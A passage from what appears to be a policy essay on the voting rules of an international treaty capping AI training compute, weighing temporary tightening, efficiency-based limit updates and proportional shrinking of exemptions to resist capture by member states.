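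One remedy is to let a small number of votes tighten the ban only temporarily. Six votes could lower the limit for a year, but keeping it there would take eight. Six members could then no longer impose a permanent restriction, provided the treaty barred them from readopting it without new evidence. The drawback is that a captor who wanted a weaker ban would need to control only 8 members, instead of 10, to end a sound tightening.

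The treaty could also limit easy tightening to changes that restore the original level of protection against the capability it names. If tests showed that algorithms had become three times as efficient, six votes could lower the limit from 10²⁴ to about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Lowering it to 10²² would change what the ban prohibits and would need ten votes. Routine updates would stay fast, but whoever runs the tests could decide which changes count as routine.

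A further provision could reduce countries' incentive to tighten the ban against rivals. Whenever the council lowered the general limit, every existing exemption would shrink by the same factor, so countries that voted for a stricter ban would also tighten the limits on their own exempt projects. But countries would keep the models they had already trained, so the country with the strongest models would still gain from a lower limit.
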